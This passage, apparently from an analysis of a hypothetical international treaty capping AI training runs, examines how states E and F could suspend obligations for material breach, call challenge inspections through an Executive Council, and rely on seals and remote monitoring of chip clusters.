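| Stay below the training limit | Suspended from 1 September 2031 if E committed a material breach; ends 1 June 2032 if the treaty permits withdrawal | Same suspension date, unless another article excludes it; ends 1 June 2032 | Ends 1 September 2033 |
| Report and admit inspectors | Same dates | Same suspension date; otherwise ends 1 June 2032, after F has given up its chip clusters | If E is attacking F's territory, can lapse from 1 June to 30 August 2031, renewable; ends 1 September 2033 |

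E's duties continue under all three texts unless it gives notice of its own, and a violation would not release it.

Suspicion alone gives F no rights under Article 60. If E was telling the truth, F's suspension has no basis, and any large run F then starts is the first violation. E can invoke that violation to start its own run. Under the silent treaty, a misread photograph could lead two governments that had both complied to race each other.

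Under the institute's draft, F could find out through a challenge inspection if a majority of the 15-member Executive Council approved it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. However, ten members must attend for the vote to count, so six could block the inspection by staying away, and the inspectors would still need a safe route to the site. Leaving the treaty would be a poor choice for F, because it would surrender its chips while E kept its own. In Scher and colleagues' version, the Executive Council's initial members are the United States and China, so a war between them could leave the two enemies in control of the council.

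The illustrative clause forbids F to suspend anything, but F can demand that E keep its seals, power records and remote monitoring in place, as the clause requires even if E has shut inspectors out. If E disables them and no damage explains it, other parties can establish that violation without entering the building, although they will not learn what the chips were doing.

If F was wrong about the data centre, the clause has prevented two forbidden runs. But if F was right, it keeps fighting at a disadvantage and can rely only on collective remedies. The other parties would then have to offer F help it could use during the war, such as intelligence, air defences or computing time for the models it may lawfully run.
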